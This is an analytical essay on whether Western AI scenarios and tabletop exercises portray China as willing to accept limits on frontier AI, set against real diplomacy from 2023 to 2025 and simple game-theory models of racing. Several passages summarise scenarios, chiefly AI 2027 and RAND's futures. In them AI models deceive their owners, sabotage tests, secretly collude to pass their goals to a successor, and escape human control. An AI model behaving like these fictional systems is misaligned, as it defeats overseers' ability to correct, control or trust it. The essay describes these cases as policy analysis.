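# Whether Western AI scenarios portray Beijing as open to AI risk agreements, tested against the diplomacy of 2023 to 2025

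## Scenarios, agreements and who speaks for Beijing

Think tanks, governments and forecasting groups in North America and Europe write or play out scenarios about advanced AI, which officials use to prepare for possible futures. China usually appears as the main rival of the United States. When a scenario includes a proposal to limit the most capable systems, its writers or players have to decide how Beijing responds. Since 2023, Beijing has responded to real proposals at summits, in talks with Washington and in its own rules. It matters whether the invented responses match the real ones, because the invented ones support an argument for racing.

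Choussat and Khoja (2026) describe and dispute that argument in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*. The argument is that the United States has no choice but to race, because even if it slowed its own developers, it could not make sure that China was doing the same. American politicians use a shorter version against domestic regulation. An article in Lawfare quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who said the way to beat China is to "outrace them in innovation", and a trade-group leader who called a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws "important in the race against China".

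The LessWrong essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that this reasoning has the form of a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. If that model were right, Beijing's attitude would hardly matter, since Washington would race even if China stopped. But the choice is different for someone who races only for fear that China won't stop. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Washington values a mutual halt at 4, racing alone at 3, a race between both at 2 and halting alone at 0, and let *p* be the probability that China halts too. Halting is worth 4*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so halting is better when *p* exceeds two thirds. In a scenario where China refuses every limit, *p* is zero. A reader who takes that scenario for a forecast will conclude, without looking at any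 evidence about China, that America must race.

Whether China is racing to develop AI is a separate question from whether it would accept limits. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China in 2025 that it was not racing, because they saw no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project for AI and thought the leadership was more interested in spreading AI through the economy. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) came to much the same view in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. Even if they are right, a government that is not racing could still refuse a limit because it wants its firms to catch up or will not let foreigners into its data centres. A government that is racing from behind might welcome a limit that also binds the leader.

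### What a scenario is

Scenario writers deliberately include futures that they think unlikely. *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota's report on a workshop that a Canadian think tank and the Canadian government held in Ottawa in March 2025, describes the method. The writers take several futures, some of them extreme, and ask what would follow if each happened, rather than which is most probable. The report's five scenarios come from three variables: how fast AI capabilities grow, how reliably people can control the systems, and how many leading developers there are and how far apart they are. China's willingness to sign agreements is not one of the three. Every scenario holds most of the world fixed in this way, and may therefore rest on assumptions that nobody in the room has examined.

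The limits at issue usually apply to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Because those models keep changing, a treaty needs a steadier measure. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) relies on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, but definitions vary. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke require only that it match humans on most cognitive tasks, while Rendall and his co-authors require it to perform at least as well as the most competent humans. The choice of definition can change the advice officials give. Loss of control, meaning that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, is especially important in arguments for cooperation because a country does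 not escape it by winning the AI race.

In a written narrative, one author or a small team decides every move, including Beijing's, whereas players in a tabletop exercise take assigned roles and make decisions as events unfold. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of one such exercise at RAND, an American research organisation. The players advised the US president in a discussion chaired by a simulated National Security Advisor. In the first turn, they read intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within twelve months. In the second, they learned that a leading American company had crossed a threshold it claimed was AGI and wanted government support. Their recommendations depended partly on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought that left. Those most worried about safety leaned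 towards an understanding with China, while those most worried about falling behind wanted to counter it.

In that exercise, the script set China's main move. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown*, by contrast, participants played the CIA, the State Department and the People's Republic. A live player, unlike a written narrative, can surprise the organisers, but the surprise is still one person's guess about Beijing. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* have run to hundreds of simulations, but repetition shows only how consistently players guess, not whether they are right about Beijing.

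### Five levels of commitment

An AI risk agreement is any commitment between governments meant to reduce dangers from AI. The term is so broad that "open to an agreement" is vague unless the kind of agreement is specified. Agreements can be sorted into five levels of commitment, ordered roughly by how much they demand of governments. Arms control outside AI has an example of each.

1. Attending talks. Delegations from NATO and the Warsaw Pact met in Vienna from 1973 to 1989 to negotiate cuts to their armies in Central Europe. They never agreed on any.
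2. Signing general principles. In January 2022 the leaders of five nuclear powers, China's among them, affirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". None of them had to change anything in its arsenal.
3. Making a specific mutual pledge. In June 1998 Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin announced that the United States and China would not target their strategic nuclear weapons at each other. The content was definite and each side owed it to the other, but neither could check, and crews can retarget a missile in minutes.
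4. Limiting one's own developers. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 obliges each member to prevent anyone under its jurisdiction from making such weapons, private laboratories included. It has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret programme after joining.
5. Accepting verification, the means by which each side can check on the other. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, international inspectors visit commercial chemical plants in member states, including China.

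A government can restrict its own companies without a treaty, for reasons of its own. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, expects the most important safety measures to be domestic for now, and doubts that either China or the United States will act because the other has promised to. So a strict Chinese rule shows that Beijing can restrain its developers, but not whether it would do so as part of a bargain.

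Most serious proposals for frontier AI ask for the fifth level. In the 2025 draft treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China caps the scale of AI training. Because the parties do not trust each other, the coalition tracks AI chips to check compliance. In a passage that appears in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, the American AI company Anthropic sets a similar condition for a pause. Leading laboratories in several countries would have to stop, and each would have to be able to verify that the others had.

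### Cheap talk and costly signals

A builder's promise to finish a kitchen by June tells the customer very little, because a builder who expects to finish in September would say the same. Game theorists call such a promise cheap talk. Signing a contract that takes a week's pay off the bill for every week of delay is what they call a costly signal. It tells the customer much more, because the contract costs an unreliable builder more than a reliable one, and a builder who expects to finish in September would not sign. A fee that both builders had to pay would not help the customer tell them apart.

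The same logic applies to governments. A government that intends to ignore the outcome can send a delegation to Geneva as easily as one that means to honour it, but it risks more by admitting inspectors, who may catch it. Stronger commitments therefore tend to be harder to make, though there are exceptions. A vague principle may be hard to endorse if it contradicts what a leader has told the public at home, and a detailed pledge may be easy if the government never planned to do what it forswears. Statements that are easy to make can still be useful when neither side gains by misleading the other, as when two drivers approaching a narrow bridge settle who goes first with a wave of the hand. The more the two governments fear the same thing, the more an AI statement can work this way.

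### Who speaks for Beijing

Officials from six Chinese bodies with quite different jobs met American officials in Geneva on 14 May 2024, at the first talks between the two governments devoted to AI. *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (Watson, 2024) lists the six as the foreign ministry, the science ministry, the planning commission, the cyberspace regulator, the industry ministry and the Party's foreign affairs office.

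The Ministry of Foreign Affairs conducts China's AI diplomacy. Its department for North America and Oceania ran the Geneva meeting, and the ministry's account, translated by the newsletter Geopolitechs, lists the department's head, Yang Tao, as co-chair. Sheehan reports that the Department of Arms Control has since taken over coordination of AI within the ministry. The Communist Party's Central Foreign Affairs Commission directs foreign policy from above the ministry. Its office also attended the Geneva meeting, which was a little unusual because party bodies traditionally leave formal diplomacy to the state.

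Binding rules come mainly from the Cyberspace Administration of China. Sheehan calls it the lead author and enforcer of the country's regulations on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI. It also runs the system under which companies register models and test them before release. For years its main concern was political content, but more recently it and its subordinate bodies have turned to cyberattacks, AI agents and loss of control as well. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology co-signs these regulations, supplies much of the technical work behind them, and oversees industrial uses of AI and the related standards.

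After ChatGPT appeared, according to Sheehan, the leadership quietly tasked the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planner, with coordinating AI policy across ministries. The commission also leads the national plan for spreading AI through the economy. The Ministry of Science and Technology, the likely author of the 2017 national AI plan, now advises the top leadership on where science is heading and funds large projects, but is less involved in regulation. It sent a vice-minister to the British summit of 2023.

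None of the six both understands frontier models and has the power to restrain them across the whole state. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* makes this its central point and finds the same fault in Washington. The foreign ministry can frame principles but lacks the technical staff, rank and budget to direct the planners, the regulators or the army. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which Beijing's experts present as the counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, is a network of existing institutions. Some of its members test models, but the association itself does not. On the five-level scale, the foreign ministry can deliver attendance and signatures more or less on its own authority. A limit on Chinese developers would need the cyberspace regulator, the industry ministry and probably the planners. Verification would also need the security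 services, which were not on the Geneva list.

Beijing's representatives in AI talks with Washington have already changed once. When the talks resumed in September 2026, at a round of trade negotiations in New York, Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). At a briefing, the commerce ministry placed the dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Four days later, a foreign ministry spokesperson said the United Nations should remain the main channel for governing AI, with the American dialogue alongside it, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Both ministries were speaking for Beijing, but they would have given an outsider different ideas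 of what the talks were for.

### Timeline, October 2023 to December 2025

Dates for the foreign ministry's own documents are the posting dates on its page *Artificial Intelligence Issues*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 October 2023 | China publishes the Global AI Governance Initiative |
| 1–2 November 2023 | China attends the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, and signs its declaration |
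| 15 November 2023 | Presidents Biden and Xi, meeting at Woodside, California, agree to hold expert talks on AI |
| 14 May 2024 | US and Chinese officials hold AI talks in Geneva |
| 21–22 May 2024 | Governments and companies meet for the second AI summit, in Seoul |
| 1 July 2024 | The UN General Assembly adopts a Chinese-sponsored resolution on AI capacity-building |
| 4 July 2024 | China publishes the Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance |
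| September 2024 | Chinese standards bodies issue the AI Safety Governance Framework |
| 9–10 September 2024 | China attends a summit on military AI in Seoul and does not endorse its final document |
| 27 September 2024 | China publishes its AI Capacity-Building Action Plan |
| 16 November 2024 | Biden and Xi, meeting in Lima, affirm human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| December 2024 | Seventeen Chinese companies sign voluntary AI safety commitments |
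| 10–11 February 2025 | Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing attends the AI Action Summit in Paris |
| 21 April 2025 | China posts its submission to the United Nations on military AI |
| 26 July 2025 | China publishes the Global AI Governance Action Plan |
| 1 September 2025 | Chinese rules on labelling AI-generated content take effect |
| 15 September 2025 | Chinese standards bodies issue version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework |
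| 24 September 2025 | China publishes the AI+ International Cooperation Initiative |
| 28 October 2025 | China's legislature amends the Cybersecurity Law to cover AI |
| November 2025 | Xi promotes a World AI Cooperation Organization at the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit in South Korea |
| December 2025 | The cyberspace regulator publishes draft rules on AI services that imitate human personality |

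## What Western scenarios have Beijing do when limits are proposed

In eleven written futures, taken from three works, Beijing never flatly refuses a limit on frontier AI. It asks for a limit in three of them, and in another it signs one and then cheats, as Washington does too. In the remaining seven, nobody proposes a limit to it. Scenario writers nonetheless have a reputation for assuming that Beijing would never accept one. Rendall and colleagues object to a broader version of that outlook, a narrative in which a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, is inevitable. Their example is Graham Allison, a Harvard scholar of great-power conflict, who writes that the United States "can compete—and win".

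Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote two of the eleven scenarios in *AI 2027*, which follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, month by month. They aimed for predictive accuracy and drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The story splits in October 2027, when a committee decides whether to keep using a model that seems to be working against its makers. In the race ending, the committee keeps using the model. In the slowdown ending, the committee pulls back, and OpenBrain rebuilds its models so that people can read their reasoning.

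In the RAND report *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025), Pavel, Ke and colleagues describe eight more futures. Each pairs either one or several developers of AGI with one of four outcomes: a stronger United States, stronger US adversaries, both sides weakened, or a halt to AGI. They chose the futures for their potential consequences rather than their likelihood, and revised them after 26 interviews. The eleventh future is a short story in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a study of how governments could check that a rival was complying with an agreement.

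Three strategy papers contain more argument than narrative, but each implies something about Chinese conduct. They are *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher; *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang; and *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), which Jacob Stokes wrote for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The last two works are RAND tabletop exercises. *Two Moonshots* is the game about a $200 billion Chinese AGI programme, and in *Robot Insurgency*, by Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), rogue AI agents attack the United States.

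In the table, Beijing "seeks" a limit if it proposes one itself, "accepts" if it signs one, and "refuses" if it rejects an offer. The entry is "nobody asks" if no one makes an offer. The level is the highest the episode reaches on the scale from attending talks (1) to accepting verification (5).

| Future, paper or game | Beijing and a limit | Level | What comes of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Seeks a pause treaty | 4 or 5 | Washington declines in 2027; a monitored deal in 2029 turns out to be a trick by the AIs |
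| Kokotajlo and colleagues, slowdown ending | Seeks a mutual slowdown, later accepts a treaty | 5 | Both sides start replacing their chips in August 2028 |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, second story | Seeks, under threat of war | 5, mostly for the United States | China checks that American development is slow |
| Pavel and colleagues, "The Corked Bottle" | Accepts, then cheats | 5 | Both powers sign and both evade |
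| Pavel and colleagues, seven other futures | Nobody asks | None | One side dominates, both compete, or both lose control |
| Aschenbrenner | Would not keep an early limit | 5 | America should win first and offer terms afterwards |
| Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang | Nobody asks | None | Each side holds the other back by threatening sabotage |
| CNAS | Nobody asks | 1 | Advice to open a channel for talks |
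| Predd and colleagues, *Two Moonshots* | Nobody asks | None | Players split between racing and an understanding |
| Smith and colleagues, *Robot Insurgency* | Nobody asks | 3 | Players want fast cooperation if a rogue AI is to blame |

### Where Beijing asks for a limit

Beijing wants a treaty in *AI 2027* because it is losing. By August 2027, before the story branches, China has 10 per cent of the world's computing power for AI. OpenBrain alone has 20 per cent, and American companies together have 70. China is two months behind, and its models speed up its research tenfold, compared with 25-fold at OpenBrain. Among Chinese officials, even the doves suggest stealing OpenBrain's model again, perhaps by getting someone inside a datacentre, while the hawks want to move against Taiwan. Beijing also sounds out American diplomats about arms control, but the overtures "lead nowhere". Washington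 is also considering a treaty, and its diplomats recognise that large datacentres would be hard to hide, but the administration would rather widen its lead.

In AI 2027, a whistleblower reveals in October that OpenBrain's newest model may be out of control. European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and China joins in, along with Russia, India and Israel. That puts Beijing at about the second level, general principles. But Beijing would make the same call whether or not it meant to stop its own work, because a pause would hold back OpenBrain, the leading developer, more than anyone else. In the scenario, Chinese and Russian bots have also spent years trying to turn Americans against AI.

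In the race ending, Beijing goes further in November, when DeepCent is three months behind. The General Secretary fears that a sufficiently advanced America could easily bring down his government, and Chinese safety researchers have frightened him with evidence that the AI may be turning against its makers. He offers "unprecedented concessions" in return for a treaty to pause. Most Americans favour talks, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why anyone would stop while winning, and the race goes on. AI 2027 does not list the concessions. If they included foreign inspectors at DeepCent's datacentre, the offer would be the strongest kind of costly signal. If they were about trade or Taiwan, it would show how badly Beijing wanted America to stop, but very little about what it would accept at home.

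Two years later, the race ending does produce a monitored agreement. Both countries, now full of new weapons, agree to replace their AIs with a single successor, which the AIs of both sides are supposed to design to want both nations to flourish. America replaces its chips under international monitoring. But the two AIs have already secretly agreed to give the successor their own goals, and in 2030 it kills nearly everybody. Beijing accepts verification in this scenario, and it works for the chips, but the agreement fails because neither government can tell what goals the successor has.

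The slowdown ending takes longer to reach a treaty, and both governments cause the delay. In December 2027 the two countries' AIs are about equally capable, but the President has merged OpenBrain's American rivals into it, giving it five times DeepCent's computing power. China expects to fall behind for good, so it wants a mutual slowdown and is considering war if it cannot get one. Diplomats discuss a pause, a merger of the two research programmes and an inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and engineers in both countries have already been working on ways to enforce such arrangements. The two governments reach no agreement at this stage because neither wants to look as if it is giving in, and neither fully believes that verification would detect cheating by the other. America tightens its export controls instead.

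The United States passes up a second chance at a compromise with China in February 2028, when OpenBrain's model presents it as an option and the President chooses to go for victory. Beijing's clearest refusal in either ending comes at a summit in June. American diplomats warn that DeepCent's new model is probably deceiving its owners, and say they can prove it if China hands over the weights, the file of numbers that makes up the trained model. Chinese leaders suspect a trick and decline. The Americans then offer a set of tests for China to run in its own datacentres. China has older models run them, and they find nothing wrong. The Americans suggest that DeepCent's new model sabotaged the tests.

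Beijing declines to hand over its model's weights at the summit, but this should not be counted as a refusal of limits, because nobody there has proposed any. The Americans do not offer their own model's weights in exchange. The two countries have also been hacking each other for months, and by February American attacks had cut China's pace by 40 per cent. Any government in that position would hesitate to give the attacker a copy of its most valuable software. Beijing does agree to the tests, which require it to give up less. The American warning is true in the story, so a reader who knows the ending sees Beijing as stubborn, but a Chinese official would see its decision as ordinary caution.

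In *AI 2027*, the treaty comes in July, and the AIs negotiate it. DeepCent's model secretly offers to betray its owners, and OpenBrain's model accepts and tells the White House. In public, the two governments sign what looks like an excellent deal for both. From August, chip factories switch to making chips that can run only treaty-compliant AI, and the two countries replace their existing chips at the same pace so that neither gains by backing out halfway. On the five-level scale, this is the strongest commitment in any of the eleven futures. It also leads to the fall of the Communist Party around 2030, when protests break out in China and the AI systems the Party relies on sabotage its attempts to suppress them. A Chinese official reading the scenario would learn that Americans expect a verified treaty to end in regime change.

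In AI 2027, the two endings include several missed chances to limit AI. Washington turns away a Chinese approach in August 2027, and does so again that November in the race ending. In December of the slowdown ending, both sides hold back from limits. In none of these cases does an American offer fail because Beijing refuses it. Kokotajlo and colleagues based the race ending on what seemed most plausible to them and added the slowdown afterwards to show a more hopeful outcome, so the treaty that both governments carry out appears in the ending they thought less likely. That ending is less likely because it depends on OpenBrain's committee deciding to pull back, while China's attitude is much the same in both.

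Beijing is even more insistent in the second story in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. An American company, working with the government, builds a system in early 2026 that can do almost all remote work, and nobody steals it. The United States holds about 80 per cent of the world's AI chips. China fears that the Americans will use the system to build AI far beyond human ability, and threatens war unless they stop. To avoid a conflict that could turn nuclear, the two sides reach an agreement with mostly one-way monitoring, in which China checks that American development is moving slowly. China has too few chips for the Americans to have much to monitor. In return for letting America keep its lead, China might get access to the previous generation of models, or a payment out of American growth.

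In this story Beijing wants someone else to be verified, so the story gives little evidence of whether China would open its own datacentres, as a limit on both countries would require. *AI 2027* leaves the same doubt, because Beijing's interest in a treaty grows as it falls further behind the leader. In all three stories where China seeks a limit, it is the weaker side in chips and fears what the stronger side will do. That is plausible, since a limit that freezes the leader is worth most to the follower, but none of the eleven scenarios shows China in the lead and having to decide whether to stop.

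### Where an agreement does not hold

In "The Corked Bottle", by Pavel and colleagues, governments write a treaty after a large-scale malfunction alarms them, perhaps one that damages critical infrastructure. The treaty restricts AGI development and opens datacentres to international monitoring. The United States and China both sign, but they evade it and keep funding powerful AI, though more slowly than they would have without the treaty. The monitoring has gaps, and each government watches the other for indirect signs of cheating, such as a run of scientific breakthroughs, a jump in economic growth or unexplained building work. Both fear unreliable AI but want it anyway, and Pavel and colleagues describe them as stuck in a prisoner's dilemma.

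At the fifth level here, China signs the treaty and cheats, but America does the same for the same reasons, so the story is no more evidence of Chinese bad faith than of American. The treaty still slows development and keeps AGI away from terrorists and other non-state groups. Its stated weakness is poor verification.

The comparisons that Pavel and his co-authors draw are less reassuring than they may look, because neither treaty they cite required China to open its weapons to inspection. They liken the treaty's terms to those of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which requires inspections only of countries without nuclear weapons and so exempts China, one of the five recognised nuclear powers. They also mention the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which did send inspectors to missile sites but covered only American and Soviet missiles. "The Corked Bottle" requires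 China to consent to inspection of the thing it most wants to build.

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* comes closest to portraying the refusal that critics complain of. He calls the hope of an international safety treaty fanciful, because a country that broke out of one could gain a decisive advantage before anyone stopped it. He would expect this incentive to tempt Washington as well as Beijing. He proposes that America build a comfortable lead and then offer China terms, including a share of the civilian benefits. Beijing accepts a limit in his account too, but only after it has lost the race.

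### Where nobody asks

In seven of RAND's eight futures, no one offers China a limit to accept or refuse. In two of them, America restricts access to AI. In the first, the United States and its allies keep advanced chips, data and finished systems away from their adversaries and pull ahead. In "The New '90s", Washington takes direct control of AGI and decides who may use it, and everyone else trails by more than a year. In a third, China leads because AGI suits authoritarian government, and Beijing exports surveillance systems across Latin America, Africa and the Middle East. In "The Wild Frontier", AGI is so cheap that no state can control who has it, so a treaty between two governments would do little good.

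"Cold War 2" is the scenario that best fits the common charge. The two powers reach rough parity, and neither feels able to let the other gain an advantage from AGI. The rivalry leaves little room for coordination, even on accidents. The reluctance is mutual, and no one proposes an agreement, so the scenario doesn't show Beijing refusing one. As a partial remedy, the paper recommends more openness about AGI development and informal talks between experts outside government, on the grounds that such talks have calmed earlier rivalries and could identify areas for limited cooperation.

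Two of the other stories give China nearly the same predicament and much the same fears, but end differently. In "Mushroom Cloud Computing", China sees America pulling ahead in AI while export controls choke its supply of chips, and fears that it will never catch up. The story compares its position to Japan's before the attack on Pearl Harbor. China responds by pressing harder on Taiwan, possibly with the threat of force, and the crisis could run out of control. In the second story in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, China is also far behind and also threatens war, but the threat leads to an agreement, because the paper is a study of agreements. Pavel and his co-authors needed a story for the box in their grid marked "halted", with one actor ahead, and they wrote a war in which nobody makes an offer.

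In "The AGI Coup", AI systems escape human control and become the dominant power in the world, yet Washington and Beijing never try to prevent this together. Companies and armies race to deploy AI instead. This is the most surprising omission, because loss of control is the danger that gives the two governments the strongest common interest. It may be partly explained by whom RAND consulted. RAND acknowledges that it interviewed mainly AI experts, and that any blind spots in what they considered important may have carried over into the scenarios. Engineers asked about the future of AGI are likely to have more to say about chips and alignment (making AI do what people intend) than about which agreements the Chinese foreign ministry might sign.

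Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang leave the question out for a different reason. In *Superintelligence Strategy* they argue that a country which saw a rival making a bid for overwhelming AI power would sabotage it, by hacking or if necessary by bombing datacentres, and that fear of this would restrain everyone. Because this restraint requires no agreement, Beijing's willingness to negotiate matters less than its ability to do damage and its belief that America can do the same. Kokotajlo and colleagues refer to this argument in a note when they have China consider war in December 2027.

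CNAS does discuss talks. The paper divides the coming competition into four phases: both countries pursue AGI, one is close to it, one has it, and both have it. In every phase, rivalry conflicts with the need for some coordination, and CNAS advises Washington to manage that tension instead of choosing a side. It recommends diplomatic channels with China that have AGI on the agenda, which is the first level of commitment. It also recommends an exercise to test when and how America might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and preparations to steal the technology if China gets there first. Each of those may be sensible planning, but CNAS recommends no exercise to find out what China would agree to. That omission is odd, because the paper treats AGI as a rising priority in Beijing that may never become the central goal it is in Silicon Valley.

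Cass-Beggs and da Mota report one main finding from the Ottawa workshop, that governments must prepare for the full range of AI futures, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. The dangers they list range from attacks by rogue actors to the relative decline of countries that adopt AI too slowly. *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) in Brussels, gives each scenario two endings to show how much still depends on choices. In its "Plateau" scenario, AI runs into technical limits and remains useful for narrow work but never reaches general intelligence. Governments in that world would have little reason to propose a limit on frontier systems to China or anyone else.

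### Who plays China

A written scenario has to include some response from Beijing, but no player represents Beijing in RAND's exercises. All the players advise the American president, in a two-hour session that needs no preparation. Girven, describing the programme for RAND, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players a run. The format suits the exercises' aim, which is to find out what American officials would need in a crisis.

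Games suit questions about China much less well. In *Two Moonshots*, Predd and colleagues assume that China will race to build AGI, and leave the players to judge whether its timetable is believable. Much of the players' discussion is about what holds American companies back, and they propose investment, looser energy regulation and giving the companies access to sensitive or even classified data. Some players recognise that measures to speed up America could make a crisis with China less stable. The game cannot show whether those who favour an understanding with Beijing would get one, because none of the players can speak for Beijing.

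*Robot Insurgency* has the same gap. Smith and colleagues ran it four times over two months from spring 2025. In the first turn, a cyberattack has taken over vehicles, drones and robots and disrupted water and power systems across the United States. In Los Angeles, 26 people are dead. Similar attacks are happening worldwide, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that the attackers are AI agents acting on their own, which have spread through computer systems everywhere and begun to take over factories.

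The players' recommendations depended almost entirely on whom they blamed. If China had done it, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to move first to block Chinese action elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI had done it, they thought an effective response would require cooperating quickly with China to lock down networks before the agents spread further. They also saw that they could not do all of these at once, since a government rushing forces to the Taiwan Strait is in a poor position to ask Beijing for deep collaboration. They therefore put a high value on being able to trace such an attack quickly, and looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating possibly compromised datacentres.

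This is good evidence that experienced Americans will look to China for help when the threat is an AI that belongs to nobody. The players reached that view even though the game's script gave them strong reason to suspect China first. There were 50 players in four groups of eleven to fourteen, of whom 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The third group had only one person from government among its twelve members, while everyone in the fourth had served in government or still did. The players had in mind emergency cooperation in which each side would shut down its own infected systems, so it comes nearest to a specific mutual pledge on the five-level scale. It would not have limited what anyone could build afterwards.

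The second turn of RAND's game would be much harder with a Chinese team. The Chinese players would have spent a week under attack themselves, perhaps suspecting Washington and watching for American ships near Taiwan. The Americans would then tell them that a machine was responsible and ask for their help. They might agree at once, or they might suspect a trick, as the Chinese leaders do in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. The American players never have to find evidence that would convince a sceptical Beijing, although that may be the most useful thing they could prepare.

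In some games, such as Intelligence Rising, teams play the Chinese government as well as other governments and companies over several rounds of AI development. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games that facilitators oversaw over four years. It concludes that races are destabilising, that international cooperation is crucial to avoiding catastrophe, and that the interests of companies and governments are hard to align. These lessons come from the facilitators' experience of the games, and a facilitator is likely to remember the dramatic ones. The finding about cooperation also concerns its effects, not how often the Chinese team agreed to cooperate.

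The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, also runs tabletop exercises in which someone plays China. Kokotajlo and colleagues name these exercises among the scenario's sources, so its portrayal of a Beijing eager for a treaty may partly reflect how those players behaved. If so, the exercises and the scenario should not count as independent evidence that China would want a treaty.

A person playing China adds resistance even when only guessing at what Beijing wants. The player has a reason to ask what China gets, doubt American motives and make a counter-offer. A scripted China can do these things only if the designers thought of them beforehand. How to improve the script depends on what Beijing has actually done.

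### How far the count can be trusted

China does not refuse limits outright in any of the eleven written futures, so the charge that scenarios assume Chinese refusal fails if taken literally. A stricter count could treat signing a treaty and breaking it as refusal, which would add "The Corked Bottle". It could also include "Cold War 2", on the ground that neither power would have listened to an offer. That makes two of eleven, and in both America behaves no better than China. Among the three strategy papers, only Aschenbrenner is doubtful, saying explicitly that he expects an early treaty to fail.

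A milder criticism is justified, because most of these scenarios don't address how Beijing would respond to proposed limits. In seven of the eleven, and in both RAND exercises, no one makes an offer that Beijing could answer. This can affect readers in much the same way as a refusal. After a dozen pages about two great powers racing each other, a reader may well put the chance that China would stop near zero, without noticing that the scenario contains no argument for that estimate.

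It is much less certain that the pattern extends to Western scenarios in general. The eleven futures are better counted as three works, because one team at RAND wrote eight of them on a single grid, and the two endings of *AI 2027* share their authors and everything up to October 2027. If half of all Western scenario works had Beijing refuse a limit, three works drawn at random would still include no refusal one time in eight (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125). So even a random draw could not rule out that refusals are common elsewhere, and these works were picked by hand for being prominent, in English and about AGI.

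The choice of works also biases the results. A study of verification will include a scenario in which countries verify something, so it was almost bound to portray a willing Beijing. RAND reserved two of the eight boxes in its grid for futures in which AGI development stops, and could have filled both with treaties or both with wars, but chose one of each. All three works appeared between April and July 2025, after the Geneva talks and before the dialogue of September 2026, so they share the assumptions of a few months when the two governments were hardly discussing AI. The strategy papers cover a longer period, from June 2024 to August 2026. The latest of them recommends putting AGI on the agenda for talks, perhaps because it was written after the two presidents discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026.

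## Three views on whether Beijing would accept limits

People who argue about China policy have to say how Beijing would respond to an offer of limits on AI, which most scenario writers can avoid. They give three answers. The refusal view is that Beijing would reject real limits on frontier AI, or accept them and then cheat. The willingness view is that it would accept them if Washington accepted the same ones. The selective view is that Beijing agrees to whatever requires little sacrifice and comes to talks for other reasons, such as relief from American and allied export controls on advanced chips. The three camps disagree about the Chinese government and about what any government stands to gain by racing. Simple game theory shows how much depends on the second question.

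### When restraint pays

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), presents a simple model of the race between two countries. Each chooses, without seeing the other's choice, whether to develop AGI at a steady pace or to race, which means moving effort away from reducing risk. The country that gets there first receives a payoff *A*, and the other receives *B*, the value of adopting AGI that someone else has built. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one races, the steady country's chance falls to *x*, which is below one half. If either races, both countries' payoffs fall by *c*, which represents the dangers of hurried development, such as losing control of the system, new weapons in the wrong hands, or war.

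Suppose, with invented numbers, that *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is one quarter. If both hold back, each can expect half of 10 plus half of 2, which is 6. A country that races alone can expect three quarters of 10 plus a quarter of 2, which is 8, less the cost *c*. Its steady rival can expect 4, less *c*. If both race, each can expect 6, less *c*. With *c* at 1, the payoffs are these, Washington's first and Beijing's second:

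| | Beijing holds back | Beijing races |
|---|---|---|
| **Washington holds back** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **Washington races** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If Beijing holds back, Washington gets 7 by racing and 6 by holding back. If Beijing races, Washington gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. Racing is better either way, and Beijing's payoffs are the same, so both race and each gets 5 instead of 6. A promise to hold back would not change this, because each side would do better by breaking it even if the other kept it.

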